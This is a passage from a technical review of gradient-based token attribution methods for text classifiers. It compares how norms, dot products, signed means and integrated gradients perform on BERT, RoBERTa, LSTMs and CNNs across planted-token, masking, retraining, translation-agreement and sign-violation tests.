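The signed mean of the gradient did badly on both models, and on BERT this follows from the model's design. Layer normalization subtracts each vector's mean, and BERT's embeddings go straight into it, so adding the same amount to every entry of an embedding doesn't change the output. The derivatives for that token must then cancel exactly:

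g_1 + … + g_d = 0

The signed mean is therefore zero for every token, apart from rounding error, so sorting the tokens by it sorts them by that error.

One detail in the results supports this inference. With two classes, switching the target from the logit to the probability can't change the order of the tokens. The switch didn't change the precision of the norms or the dot product, or of the signed mean on the LSTM. But it did change the signed mean's precision on BERT, for example from 0.38 with the logit to 0.34 with the probability for the token-in-context rule in IMDB. Rounding errors would produce this pattern. They would also tend to be larger for tokens with larger gradients, which may be why the signed mean still put planted tokens near the top around 40 percent of the time.

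Taking absolute values before averaging avoids the problem, because the resulting mean ranks tokens in the same order as the L1 norm. On the same model, precision is about 0.4 without absolute values and about 0.99 with them.

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for methods that help people find artifacts, which are accidental patterns in training data that let a model predict the label for the wrong reason. They considered the L2 norm unsuitable because it has no sign, so they used the signed mean for both the gradient and integrated gradients. Their accuracy at finding single-token shortcuts in SST2 was only 12 to 13 percent. Bastings and colleagues treat this figure as equivalent to their own precision for a single token.

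Bastings and colleagues say the signed mean explains these poor results. It is probably part of the reason, but not all of it. Their own signed mean found single planted tokens in SST2 with a precision of 0.41 to 0.43, more than three times as high as in those results. The explanation also doesn't work for integrated gradients, whose per-dimension values are normally products already, so averaging them ranks the tokens the same way as the usual sum. Even with a zero baseline, the dot-product version of integrated gradients had a precision of 0.29 on BERT for single tokens in SST2.

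The comparison also depends on how heavily each model relied on its shortcut. A faithful score should rank a shortcut low if the model makes little use of it, so differences in reliance could explain part of the gap.

### Invented tokens and a single run

Bastings and colleagues computed all their results from one checkpoint of one training run. The gap between 0.99 and 0.29 is too large to attribute to chance variation in training, especially since the norm beat the dot product on BERT in all nine rows. Smaller differences, such as the LSTM's 0.35 against 0.50 on one rule, are less certain.

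The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary, so their embeddings had no meaning before the training on the planted data. Real shortcuts are usually ordinary words, such as a surname or "not", which also have other functions in the sentence. A new token could also have an unusually short or long embedding. In a model that normalizes its input, a short embedding would raise a planted token's gradient norm whether or not the token mattered. Bastings and colleagues don't report the lengths. They point out that the same protocol works with existing words if the data contain no counterexamples to the rule. Running it that way would show whether the norm still has an advantage.

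The test also doesn't reward a correct sign. Every planted token supports the predicted label, so a norm receives the top score for ranking the token first, although it can't show which way the token pushes the prediction. A dot product of the right size with the wrong sign scores zero. No one planted tokens that opposed the prediction, which only the dot product could have distinguished from supporting ones. The near-perfect results therefore show that the norm finds influential tokens in BERT, but not whether a user could tell a token's direction from any of the scores.

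The experiments covered only two-class tasks on English text, with one BERT and one LSTM. The paper therefore recommends the L2 norm over more complex methods only to people who use BERT and want to know whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label.

### Earlier tests on recurrent networks

Before this, most of the evidence had gone against the L2 norm. Poerner and colleagues built tests in 2018 that needed no human annotation and planted no new words. In one, they shuffled the sentences of a test set and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents, then had a classifier choose a label for each hybrid. If it chose "electronics", for example, a scoring method earned a point if the word it scored highest came from a sentence whose original document was about electronics.

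The experiments used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, with two labels, and newsgroup posts on 20 topics, and trained five networks on each dataset. The GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM, the "quasi" versions replace much of the recurrence with convolutions, and the fifth is a convolutional network (CNN). The table gives the share of points earned, with the logit as the target.

| Network | Yelp: random word | Yelp: L2 norm | Yelp: dot product | Newsgroups: random word | Newsgroups: L2 norm | Newsgroups: dot product |
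|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Quasi-GRU | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Quasi-LSTM | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| CNN | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The dot product won in all ten comparisons, and on Yelp the norm was no better than picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues assume that the norm fails because it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. This makes sense for Yelp, where a hybrid review usually contains both praise and complaints. If the classifier labels such a review positive, "disgusting" may have as large a gradient as "delicious", but choosing "disgusting" counts as a miss. The planted-token test doesn't have this problem, because the planted tokens always favor the prediction and outweigh everything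 else in the text.

How well the norm does also depends on the type of network. On the newsgroup posts, it did almost as well as the dot product on the CNN but was barely better than picking a random word on the LSTM. According to the paper, the scoring is rough, since a positive review can contain negative sentences, and the figures are better for comparing methods than for judging any one of them.

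The other test used verb agreement. A network read the start of a sentence from Wikipedia and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. When the prediction was right, the highest-scoring word should have been the verb's subject. Across four recurrent networks, the L2 norm scored the subject highest 19 to 63 percent of the time, and the dot product did so 56 to 81 percent of the time. Always choosing the last word before the verb would have been right about 66 percent of the time, so the L2 norm never beat that baseline and the dot product beat it on only some networks.

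When the prediction was wrong, Poerner and colleagues checked whether each score picked a noun whose number matched the mistake. In "the link provided by the editors", a network that wrongly expects a plural verb has probably relied on "editors". The norm picked such a noun in 9 to 19 percent of cases, about as often as a random choice (12 to 13 percent), while the dot product did so in 34 to 46 percent. In these sentences the true subject usually counts against the prediction, so the norm, which has no sign, can easily pick the wrong noun. In the 2025 verb-agreement comparison on BERT-base, however, the gradient norm did far better than the plain dot product. The dot product therefore does better on recurrent networks and the norm does better on BERT, both with planted tokens and on verb agreement.

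Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) used arithmetic, where the right answer is known exactly, in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. They gave a tiny LSTM a sequence of two-number vectors, which were (n, 0) at two random positions and (0, n) everywhere else, with a different n each time. The network had to add the two numbers that appeared in the first entry or, in another version, subtract the second from the first. They trained 50 networks on each task.

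The dot product recovered the answer almost perfectly. On addition, its scores at the two positions had a correlation above 0.999 with the numbers there. On subtraction, the correlations were 0.98 for the first number and −0.99 for the second, so the signs were also right. Setting each input to zero and measuring the change, often the standard for judging other methods, did worse on subtraction. It gave the two relevant positions only 25 percent of the total score, probably because no training sequence lacked one of its numbers.

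These results leave out the gradient norm because it performed poorly, though the paper gives no figures for it. The arithmetic shows why it would. If a network has learned to add up the first entries, the output rises by 1 for every 1 added to the first entry at any position. The gradient is then (1, 0) everywhere, including the positions that hold (0, n), so every position gets the same norm. The norm correctly reflects that a number placed anywhere would change the sum, but it can't pick out the two numbers that were actually added.

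Arras and colleagues also tested the scores on film reviews with five sentiment classes, by removing up to three words from each sentence. On their scale, 0 was the effect of removing random words and 100 was the effect of removing the words that mattered most when blanked out one at a time. For sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly, removing the highest-scoring words first gave 35 when the words were scored by squared L2 norm and 66 when they were scored by dot product.

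For sentences the model had got wrong, they removed the lowest-scoring words first, using the correct class as the target. A good signed score should put words that count against the correct class at the bottom, so removing them should correct some of the mistakes. The dot product scored 31, while the norm scored −18, worse than removing words at random. A low norm marks a word that hardly affects the output, such as "the", so removing it does nothing to correct a wrong prediction.

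## Results from masking words and comparing translations

Planted words let researchers check scores against words known to matter, but only for models trained on altered data. For ordinary classifiers, researchers usually mask the highest-scoring words and measure how much performance drops. Zaman and Belinkov compare a sentence's scores with those of its translation. On BERT-like models, unsigned scores do better than the dot product on both tests, sometimes by wide margins, though the design of the tests may account for some of the gap.

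### Masking words in order of score

Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT, a CNN and an LSTM on three tasks, five times each from different random seeds. One task, e-SNLI, is to classify whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The other two are to classify the sentiment of tweets and of film reviews.

The masking test plots the classifier's macro F1, which weights every class equally, against the share of words masked. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means performance fell early. On e-SNLI, BERT starts at 89, and a model that always picks the same one of three equally common classes gets about 17. A straight-line fall from 89 to 17 would give an area of 53, and masking words in random order gave 56.05.

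The table keeps the labels "mean" and "L2" that Atanasova and colleagues use.

| Dataset (random order) | Model | Gradient times input, mean | Gradient times input, L2 | Gradient, mean | Gradient, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (56.05) | BERT | 56.98 | 37.05 | 37.98 | 38.01 |
| e-SNLI (56.05) | CNN | 47.06 | 31.55 | 34.26 | 34.16 |
| e-SNLI (56.05) | LSTM | 49.52 | 37.95 | 38.29 | 38.26 |
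| Tweets (56.45) | BERT | 55.52 | 37.04 | 39.20 | 39.29 |
| Tweets (56.45) | CNN | 64.45 | 35.86 | 35.70 | 35.67 |
| Tweets (56.45) | LSTM | 48.71 | 36.75 | 37.20 | 37.23 |
| Film reviews (49.26) | BERT | 64.47 | 50.22 | 49.32 | 49.05 |
| Film reviews (49.26) | CNN | 62.05 | 49.20 | 49.61 | 49.04 |
| Film reviews (49.26) | LSTM | 43.57 | 36.03 | 35.98 | 36.22 |

On e-SNLI, ranking tokens by the signed mean of gradient times input was no better than a random order for BERT, while the product norm and both versions of the plain gradient reduced the area by about a third. The signed mean ranks tokens in the same order as the dot product, so its results also apply to the dot product.

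The results on film reviews (labeled IMDB in the paper) are less informative. For BERT and the CNN, none of the gradient scores clearly beat a random order. BERT's results for the unsigned scores varied by about 9 points between seeds, and the test set has only 199 reviews. The reviews average 835 tokens, of which BERT reads at most 512. A long review also usually contains many words that reveal its verdict, so masking some of them leaves others.

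The LSTM seems to do better on the reviews, with areas of around 36. But its F1 was only 57 before masking, compared with 86 for BERT, and a curve that starts lower has a smaller area whichever words are masked first. Atanasova and colleagues give one random baseline per dataset, not one per model, so we can't tell how much of the LSTM's advantage comes from its lower starting F1.

### Two meanings of "mean"

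Averaging instead of taking the L2 norm makes gradient times input much worse but makes no difference to the plain gradient. This is puzzling, because if averaging itself were the problem, it should hurt both.

The explanation is the same as for the table by Zaman and Belinkov, whose software takes absolute values before averaging the plain gradient. That software is Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for the neural network framework PyTorch. Captum calls the plain gradient Saliency. According to its documentation, Saliency returns absolute values by default, and users must set the option "abs" to False to get signed derivatives. The source code takes the absolute value of every derivative before returning the results, whereas the products in gradient times input keep their signs. The default is consistent with Captum's page on *attribution algorithms*, which suggests using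 absolute values to represent importance.

Atanasova and colleagues don't name their software, but their results fit the same explanation. The two versions of the plain gradient differ by no more than 0.1 on e-SNLI and the tweets, as we would expect if one used an L1 norm and the other an L2 norm.

Guided backpropagation, which is also in both papers, is a useful control. It changes the gradient only at ReLUs, where it blocks negative values. BERT uses a smooth alternative called GELU, so guided backpropagation should return BERT's ordinary gradient with its signs intact. The L2 results on e-SNLI support this, since guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both have an area of 38.01. With the mean, guided backpropagation has an area of 53.43 and Saliency has 37.98. The only difference is that the software removes the signs from Saliency's gradients before averaging.

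Atanasova and colleagues explain the mean's poor results differently, conjecturing that averaging so many values "smooths out any differences in the values". This can't be right as stated, because dividing every token's sum by d doesn't change the order of the tokens, and their masking test depends only on that order. The absolute mean averages just as many values as the signed mean, yet it does as well as the L2 norm.

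A better version of the conjecture is that adding many signed values leaves a small remainder, which errors can easily outweigh. That problem should get worse as d grows. It seems to on e-SNLI, where the gap between the signed mean and the product norm is 20 points for BERT (768 dimensions), 16 for the CNN (300) and 12 for the LSTM (100). But on the tweets the CNN has the largest gap, at 29 points, and the LSTM still has a gap of 12 with only 50 dimensions. The models differ in much more than d, so these figures aren't enough to settle the question.

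### What each masking order rewards

Masking words from the highest score to the lowest tests signed and unsigned scores for different things. Suppose a classifier adds up the contributions of the words in "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. "Superb" contributes 3, "acting" 1, "drags" −2 and the other words nothing, for a total of 2.

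| Words masked | Signed order: next word | Total | Absolute order: next word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| 1 | superb | −1 | superb | −1 |
| 2 | acting | −2 | drags | 1 |
| 3 | a neutral word | −2 | acting | 0 |

In signed order, masking "superb" flips the prediction to negative, and it stays negative until "drags" is masked last. In absolute order, "drags" is masked second, which makes the prediction positive again. The absolute order correctly ranks "drags" as the second most influential word, but it does worse on the test because masking "drags" early reverses the flip.

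If a classifier simply adds up contributions, masking the k words with the largest signed contributions leaves the lowest possible total, so no other order can give a lower curve. An accurate signed score should therefore beat every unsigned score in this test. To reward a method for finding "drags", researchers would have to measure the size of the change in either direction, or mask in the reverse order and look for improvement.

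Atanasova and colleagues found the opposite. On e-SNLI and the tweets, every score that can't be negative beat every score that can, for all three architectures. Occlusion, one of the scores that can be negative, blanks out one word at a time and records how much the output changes. It measures a word's effect directly, yet on e-SNLI its areas were between 54 and 55, about the same as for a random order.

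The effect of masking one word may be a poor predictor of the effect of masking half the text. Their occlusion also replaces a word with zeros, while their test uses a mask token. The dot product g·x has the same mismatch, because replacing an embedding x with a mask embedding m lowers the target by g·(x − m) to first order. But neither point explains why unsigned scores always do better.

However, the dot product clearly beat the norm when Arras and colleagues removed words from film reviews given to an LSTM. So the 20-point gap for BERT is a reliable result about this test, but it is weaker evidence against summing over dimensions than it looks.

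### Predicting the classifier's confidence

The signed mean did well in another test by Atanasova and colleagues, which measured how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence. For each text, they computed the scores for every class, subtracted the other classes' scores from the predicted class's scores, and summed the differences over the tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the classifier's confidence from this sum. The table gives the average error for the CNN, where lower is better. Shapley value sampling, a slower method, averages the effect of adding a word over many random orders.

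| Score | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, signed mean | 0.110 | 0.071 | 0.090 |
| Product norm | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.114 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.114 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.093 |

The signed mean was the best method on two datasets and the best gradient score on the third. This follows from the CNN's use of ReLUs and max-pooling, which make its dot products add up to the logit, apart from the biases. The difference between two classes' sums is therefore nearly the difference between their logits, which the softmax turns into a probability. Norms don't add up to the logit, so they carry little of this information.

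The advantage disappears on BERT, where the errors on e-SNLI were 0.079 for the signed mean and 0.078 for the product norm. We would expect this because layer normalization and attention break the link between the sum of the scores and the output.

A developer can use the dot product to see how much evidence the CNN found for a class. The masking results for the same model favor the norm for finding the words whose removal would hurt it most. These are different questions, so the results don't conflict.

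### Comparing a sentence with its translation

Zaman and Belinkov avoid masked text by checking whether a method scores a sentence and its translation alike. They trained two models, a version of BERT and the related model XLM-R, three times each on English examples of the same kind of task as e-SNLI. Both models are multilingual, so Zaman and Belinkov ran them on English sentence pairs and on translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

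For each English sentence, the procedure is as follows:

1. Score every word of the English sentence and every word of the translation.
2. Match the words with an automatic aligner.
3. Where several foreign words match one English word, add up their scores. "8pm" gets the scores of "20" and "Uhr" from the German.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, between the English scores and the transferred ones.

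They then averaged the correlations over all sentences and languages. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical. When they matched words at random as a check, the correlations fell to almost zero, so the test depends on the meaning of the words.

The table compares this measure with comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the English sentences. The target is the score of the predicted class. The figures in the guided backpropagation row should be those of the plain gradient's signed mean, since guided backpropagation's L2 results match the plain gradient's to the last digit.

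| Score | Agreement across translations (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, signed mean | 0.06 | 0.295 | 0.281 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.72 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Gradient, absolute mean | 0.57 | 0.308 | 0.259 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.57 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Guided backpropagation, signed mean | 0.00 | 0.285 | 0.274 |
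| Integrated gradients, signed mean | 0.19 | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.61 | 0.310 | 0.267 |
| Length of the embedding | 0.70 | 0.311 | 0.321 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.289 |

For gradient times input, agreement ranges from almost zero to the highest of any method, depending on the reduction. The signed mean of the gradient gives a correlation of zero, as we would expect if it contains only rounding errors. Zaman and Belinkov recommend gradient times input with the L2 norm for the most faithful explanation.

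The row for embedding length is a reason to doubt that recommendation. Like the length score that Abbasi and colleagues tested, this method, which Zaman and Belinkov call Layer Activation, does not use the prediction. Yet it reaches 0.70, well above the gradient norm and close to the product norm.

A method that gives different explanations for equivalent inputs is suspect, but one that gives similar explanations may only be measuring a stable property of the words. For example, rarer words tend to have embeddings with larger norms, and a rare word usually has a rare translation, so any score that tracks word frequency would agree well across languages.

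The product norm also grows with the length of the embedding. The gradient norm alone reaches 0.57, so the product norm's extra 0.15 could come entirely from the embedding. The product norm scores only slightly higher than embedding length alone on multilingual BERT (0.707 against 0.699), and the margin is larger on XLM-R (0.734 against 0.694).

Spearman correlation also puts signed scores at a disadvantage, because it counts the order of all the words, and in most sentences only a few words matter. The rest have signed scores near zero, in an order that is mostly noise, while a norm can still rank them consistently by length or rarity. Occlusion and LIME give one score per word and so need no reduction, but they reach only 0.15 and 0.04. The low correlation for the dot product therefore can't all come from cancellation between dimensions. The models may also rely on different words in different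 languages, in which case a faithful method should give a low correlation.

### Why comprehensiveness hardly separates the scores

The same scores look very different when measured by comprehensiveness. Gradient times input gets 0.295 with the signed mean and 0.315 with the L2 norm. The order reverses if the target is the loss instead of the predicted class, with 0.307 for the signed mean and 0.298 for the L2 norm. The order also depends on the model. The signed mean does worse than the L2 norm on multilingual BERT (0.266 against 0.314) and slightly better on XLM-R (0.323 against 0.316).

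Across all the methods Zaman and Belinkov compared, the standard deviation was 0.25 for the agreement between translations but only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. They conclude that removing words adds so much noise that it hides the differences between methods.

Comprehensiveness was averaged over the usual five cutoffs, from 1 to 50 percent of the words, which probably contributes to this result. In a 30-word input, the two lowest cutoffs remove at most a word or two, so most methods will score close to zero there. The highest removes 15 words, which will damage most sentences whichever words are removed. Without a random order for comparison, it's hard to know how much of the 0.3 any ranking would get.

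Removing whole words also hides differences in how much weight each word gets, as Zhao and Aletras (2023) point out in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. Suppose two methods both rank "like" and "movie" as the top two words, but one gives nearly all the weight to "like" and the other to "movie". Comprehensiveness removes both words in either case, so the methods get the same score.

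The alternative sets each entry of a word's embedding to zero with probability a, where a is the word's score between 0 and 1. Signed scores must therefore be rescaled first, which could change what the sign means.

The measures were tested by counting how often a real explanation beat a random one. Across five methods and four datasets, the ordinary version of comprehensiveness rated the real explanation higher only 39 percent of the time, and the new version did so 53 percent of the time. For gradient times input, the figures were 36 and 53 percent. Ties may lower these figures, since the formula counts only outright wins, but neither version separates real explanations from random ones well. The two versions also rank the methods differently, with DeepLIFT first of the five under the new version and fourth under the ordinary one.

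Even so, comprehensiveness sometimes does show differences. In the GIM experiments, it rose sharply on the Gemma models after the gradient was repaired. It may be too coarse to show smaller differences in classifiers.

### Masking words and retraining

Another way to deal with strange inputs is to train the model on them. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) mask the highest-scoring tenth of the words in every text and train a new model on the masked data. If the score finds the important words, this model should do worse than one trained on randomly masked text.

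A single round of this can miss redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", from which the new model can learn the sentiment. So Madsen and colleagues recompute the scores on the new model, mask another tenth and train again, until nothing is left. Their summary figure is

faithfulness = (area between the random curve and the score's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked)

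A score of 100 percent means performance collapses at the first step, 0 means the score is no better than chance, and a negative value means it is worse than chance.

Their gradient norm isn't quite ‖g‖₂. They take the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, which has one derivative g·e_k for each word k in the vocabulary, and compute the L2 norm over all of them:

√((g·e_1)² + (g·e_2)² + …) = √(gᵀEEᵀg)

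where E is the embedding matrix. This norm gives more weight to directions in which the vocabulary's embeddings have large values. It also stays the same under any change of axes, because the change to E cancels the change to g. So it avoids one objection to the ordinary gradient norm, at the cost of using every embedding in the vocabulary. Their version of gradient times input is the dot product.

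The experiments covered both scores on an LSTM with an attention layer and on RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT. The table gives their faithfulness in percent, averaged over five seeds. The bAbI tasks are questions about short artificial stories, and answering them requires one, two or three sentences of the story.

| Dataset | RoBERTa: norm | RoBERTa: dot product | LSTM: norm | LSTM: dot product |
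|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia (health records) | 18.2 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Diabetes (health records) | 57.9 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 33.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 25.4 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 28.4 |
| SST film reviews | 26.1 | 18.6 | 7.6 | 28.0 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 50.7 | 41.0 | 18.7 | −10.7 |
| bAbI, one sentence | 64.2 | 52.1 | 66.1 | 71.2 |
| bAbI, two sentences | 57.8 | 48.1 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 34.0 | 22.4 | 73.0 | 53.9 |

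On RoBERTa, the norm has a higher average than the dot product on all eight datasets, and the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap on five of them. The advantage is mostly around ten points, much smaller than the gap on BERT with planted words. The dot product is still better than chance on most datasets.

On the LSTM, which method did better depends on the task. On both sets of film reviews, the dot product did much better than the norm, which was barely better than random masking. This agrees with the earlier tests on recurrent networks, in which the norm couldn't distinguish praise from complaints. On the diabetes records and the sentence pairs, the norm clearly did better. On the anemia records and two of the bAbI tasks, the two methods' intervals overlap.

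The figure of −10.7 means that a new LSTM did better when the dot product chose the words to mask than when they were chosen at random. Madsen and colleagues give a possible reason for such results, which they call class leakage. Benchmarks usually compute the scores for the correct class, so if "bad" supports the negative label, the procedure masks it in negative reviews. The word then remains mostly in positive reviews, and the new model can learn to associate it with the positive label.

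A signed score should leak more about the correct class than a norm. In a positive review that contains "bad", the word counts against the correct class, so the dot product ranks it last and leaves it in place, though it would tend to mask the word in a negative review. A norm would tend to mask it in both. The retraining test may therefore underrate the dot product, whereas ordinary masking should favor it if its signs are right. Recomputing the scores after each retraining limits the leakage, since the new model's scores should then pick out "bad" in the reviews where it remains. Leakage didn't stop the dot product from doing best on film reviews with the LSTM. Madsen treated signed and absolute versions as separate methods in a 2023 paper.

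The ranking of integrated gradients also varied by task. On RoBERTa it did better than both other scores on the film reviews and the sentence pairs, but on the bAbI tasks it did worst of the three, and on the hardest one its faithfulness was −27.9. It took about 50 gradient computations per text.

The test trains a new model at every step, so it measures how well a score suits an architecture and a task, not whether the score explains one particular trained model. A developer debugging a single classifier therefore can't rely on the results to choose a score for it. Madsen and colleagues decline to recommend any score in general, and advise people to measure faithfulness on their own task and model.

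## Whether the sign shows which way a token pushes

The masking and retraining tests mainly check whether a score ranks the right tokens highest. A signed score also gives each token a direction. If a loan classifier approves an application and the word "unemployed" has a dot product of −0.8, most readers would conclude that the model approved the loan in spite of that word. A gradient norm for the same word would show only that the approval score is sensitive to it. The sign is useful if it is correct, but even a correct sign is easy to misread.

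### Reading a negative score

A sign belongs to one target. Suppose a word adds 0.5 to a film-review classifier's logit for "positive" and 0.9 to its logit for "negative". With the logit for "positive" as the target, the word's score is +0.5. With the probability p of "positive" as the target, the score is

p(1 − p) × (0.5 − 0.9)

which is −0.1 when p is 0.5. Both signs are correct. The word raises the logit for "positive" but raises the rival logit more, so it makes a positive verdict less likely. Someone who wants to know whether a word helped one class to win should use the probability or the difference between two logits, a choice that matters even more for generative models.

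When the target is the loss −log p, the sign flips and the word's score becomes +0.2. Sorting tokens by the dot product with the loss gradient, highest first, therefore puts the words that count against the correct class at the top.

Using the gradient of the loss also makes the sign harder to interpret when the classifier makes mistakes, because the loss is computed for the correct class, not the predicted one. In a review that is really positive, a word with a positive dot product pushes the model towards "negative". That word opposed the prediction if the model predicted "positive", but supported it if the model wrongly predicted "negative". In a report that mixes right and wrong predictions, the sign therefore doesn't consistently show whether a word supported the prediction.

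Zaman and Belinkov's results suggest that the sign can matter little in practice. Their signed mean of gradient times input had almost the same comprehensiveness whether the target was the predicted class or the loss. If they ranked tokens by the raw scores in both cases, one ranking was roughly the reverse of the other, and the similar results would mean that the signs carried almost no information on those models.

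The sign also depends on the baseline. In the three-token example, shrinking token A's embedding to zero would lower the target by an estimated 0.2, but replacing it with token B's word would raise the target by an estimated 1.7. Token A therefore pushes the target up compared with the zero vector and down compared with token B's word. Similarly, "good" pushes toward a positive verdict compared with a blank, but away from one compared with "superb".

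The sign reflects a token's effect in its sentence, not the word's meaning on its own. Removing "not" from "not bad" would make a review sound worse, so an accurate score for "not" is positive there.

### Testing the sign by removing a token

Liu and colleagues tested how often signs are correct. Their faithfulness violation test removes the token with the largest absolute score and counts a violation if the model's confidence moves the opposite way from what the token's sign implies. They ran it on nine explanation methods, six tasks and nine datasets.

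Seven of the datasets contain only text, and for those they used LSTMs and CNNs with an added attention layer. They tested transformers only on the other two datasets, which consist of questions about images, so a "token" there can be a region of a picture. The table gives the average share of violations, with random scores as a comparison.

| Score | Has a sign | LSTMs, CNNs and other simpler attention models | Transformers |
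|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Attention weights | no | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention weights times length of the input vectors | no | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Gradient times input | yes | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention weights times their own gradients | yes | 0.069 | 0.287 |

On the simpler models, the signed scores were much more reliable. Attention weights, which are never negative, were wrong in about three cases in ten, and gradient times input was wrong in about one in eight.

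On transformers, gradient times input had a violation rate of 0.501, about what random signs would give. The size of its scores was still a rough guide to a token's influence. Liu and colleagues measured how well the absolute scores correlated with the effect of removing each token. The correlation was 0.437 on the simpler models and 0.321 on transformers, while random scores got about zero on both. These results agree with the argument that layer normalization and attention distort the dot product, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

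Depth alone seems to make signs less reliable. When Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to the simpler models on two review datasets, the violation rate rose for almost every method. The rates also varied a lot between architectures of similar depth. The rate for integrated gradients was 4 percent on one visual question answering model and 23 percent on a CNN with attention.

The paper defines gradient times input as an elementwise product but doesn't specify how it combines the products into one score per token. It probably used a sum or a mean, because Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of the two attention scores to their having only one sign, and a norm would have had the same defect. A sum and a mean would give the same violation rates. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, complain that papers often omit such details,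 which readers can then learn only from the code.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used attention weights. Each weight is a single number, so its gradient is too, and there are no dimensions to sum over. They multiplied each weight separately by its gradient, by the sign of the gradient alone, and by the gradient's absolute value.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
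|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Times the sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Times the absolute value of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Times the gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Adding the sign roughly halved the violations on Yelp. Adding only the size of the gradient helped just as much, even though the resulting score still has no sign. This is presumably because it ranked a different token first, and that token more often supported the prediction. Adding both almost eliminated the violations. An unsigned score can therefore do fairly well on this test by choosing tokens that support the predicted class, as most influential tokens do.

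The test has some weaknesses. It looks only at the top token, and in the examples that Liu and colleagues plotted, lower-ranked tokens often had the right sign. It counts a change in confidence of 0.001 the same as a change of 0.5, so noise can decide the result on inputs where the model is nearly certain. None of its three ways of removing a token sets the word's embedding to zero, which is the change that the plain dot product estimates, so a score could correctly predict the effect of zeroing the embedding but not the effect of substituting a mask token.

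Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the more common tests, do not detect wrong signs. Liu and colleagues found nearly the same scores on both for groups of inputs with different violation rates. Both tests remove many tokens at once, so a wrong sign on the top-ranked token makes little difference. Good results on a masking test are therefore no evidence that the signs are right.

### Signed and absolute scores on RoBERTa

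To test whether signs help on a text transformer, one can rank tokens by the signed score and by its absolute value, then mask them in each order. Madsen and colleagues did this with RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. Masked text may be unlike anything a model has seen, so during training they left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. The models performed as well as normally trained ones on ordinary text, and a statistical test found no sign that masked inputs were unusual for them.

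The test works like the earlier retraining test but skips the retraining, so it evaluates explanations of one specific model. The summary score is again 0 for a random order and 100 for an immediate collapse in performance.

The inputs were one-hot vectors, so the signed version is the dot product g·x and the absolute version is |g·x|. The planted-word test did not include |g·x|. As in the retraining test, the gradient norm is taken over every word in the vocabulary, not over the entries of g.

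| Score | SST2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | SNLI sentence pairs | CoLA grammar judgments | Average of 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2, over the vocabulary) | 40 | 48 | 62 | 43 | 62 |
| Dot product, signed | −12 | −6 | 9 | −8 | 16 |
| Dot product, absolute | 24 | 25 | 45 | 27 | 46 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 106 | 77 | 114 | 28 | 107 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45 | 35 | 62 | 30 | 57 |

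For the dot product, the absolute version did better on all 16 datasets, by 30 points on average, and the signed version was worse than a random order on half of them. For integrated gradients, the signed version did better on 15 of the 16, by 50 points on average, and was only slightly worse on CoLA. A larger RoBERTa showed the same pattern, except that signed integrated gradients did better on CoLA too.

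So keeping the sign made the plain dot product worse but integrated gradients better. The absolute dot product clearly beat the signed one, which supports the earlier guess that the planted words often had large dot products with the wrong sign. Even so, the gradient norm beat the absolute dot product on 15 of the 16 datasets.

The figures above 100 show what a correct sign can add. Masking only the words that support the correct class can drive the model to the opposite answer, which is worse than having no words at all. An absolute ranking also masks the words that oppose the correct class, as in the example with "superb" and "drags", so it can't push the model as far. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the comparison unfair to absolute scores and leave the judgment to the reader. But the bias can only favor signed scores, which makes the signed dot product's worse result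 more convincing.

The success of integrated gradients conflicts with the planted-word results, where it did no better on BERT than the plain dot product when both used a zero baseline. The one-hot inputs may explain part of the conflict. As the word's vector grows from zero, its position vector stays at full size, so the sum that enters layer normalization changes direction. Scaling the whole sum instead would hardly change the normalized input. Training on masked text may also have made the model smoother. Madsen and colleagues call the poor result of gradient times input curious but don't explain it.

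### Signs in randomization checks

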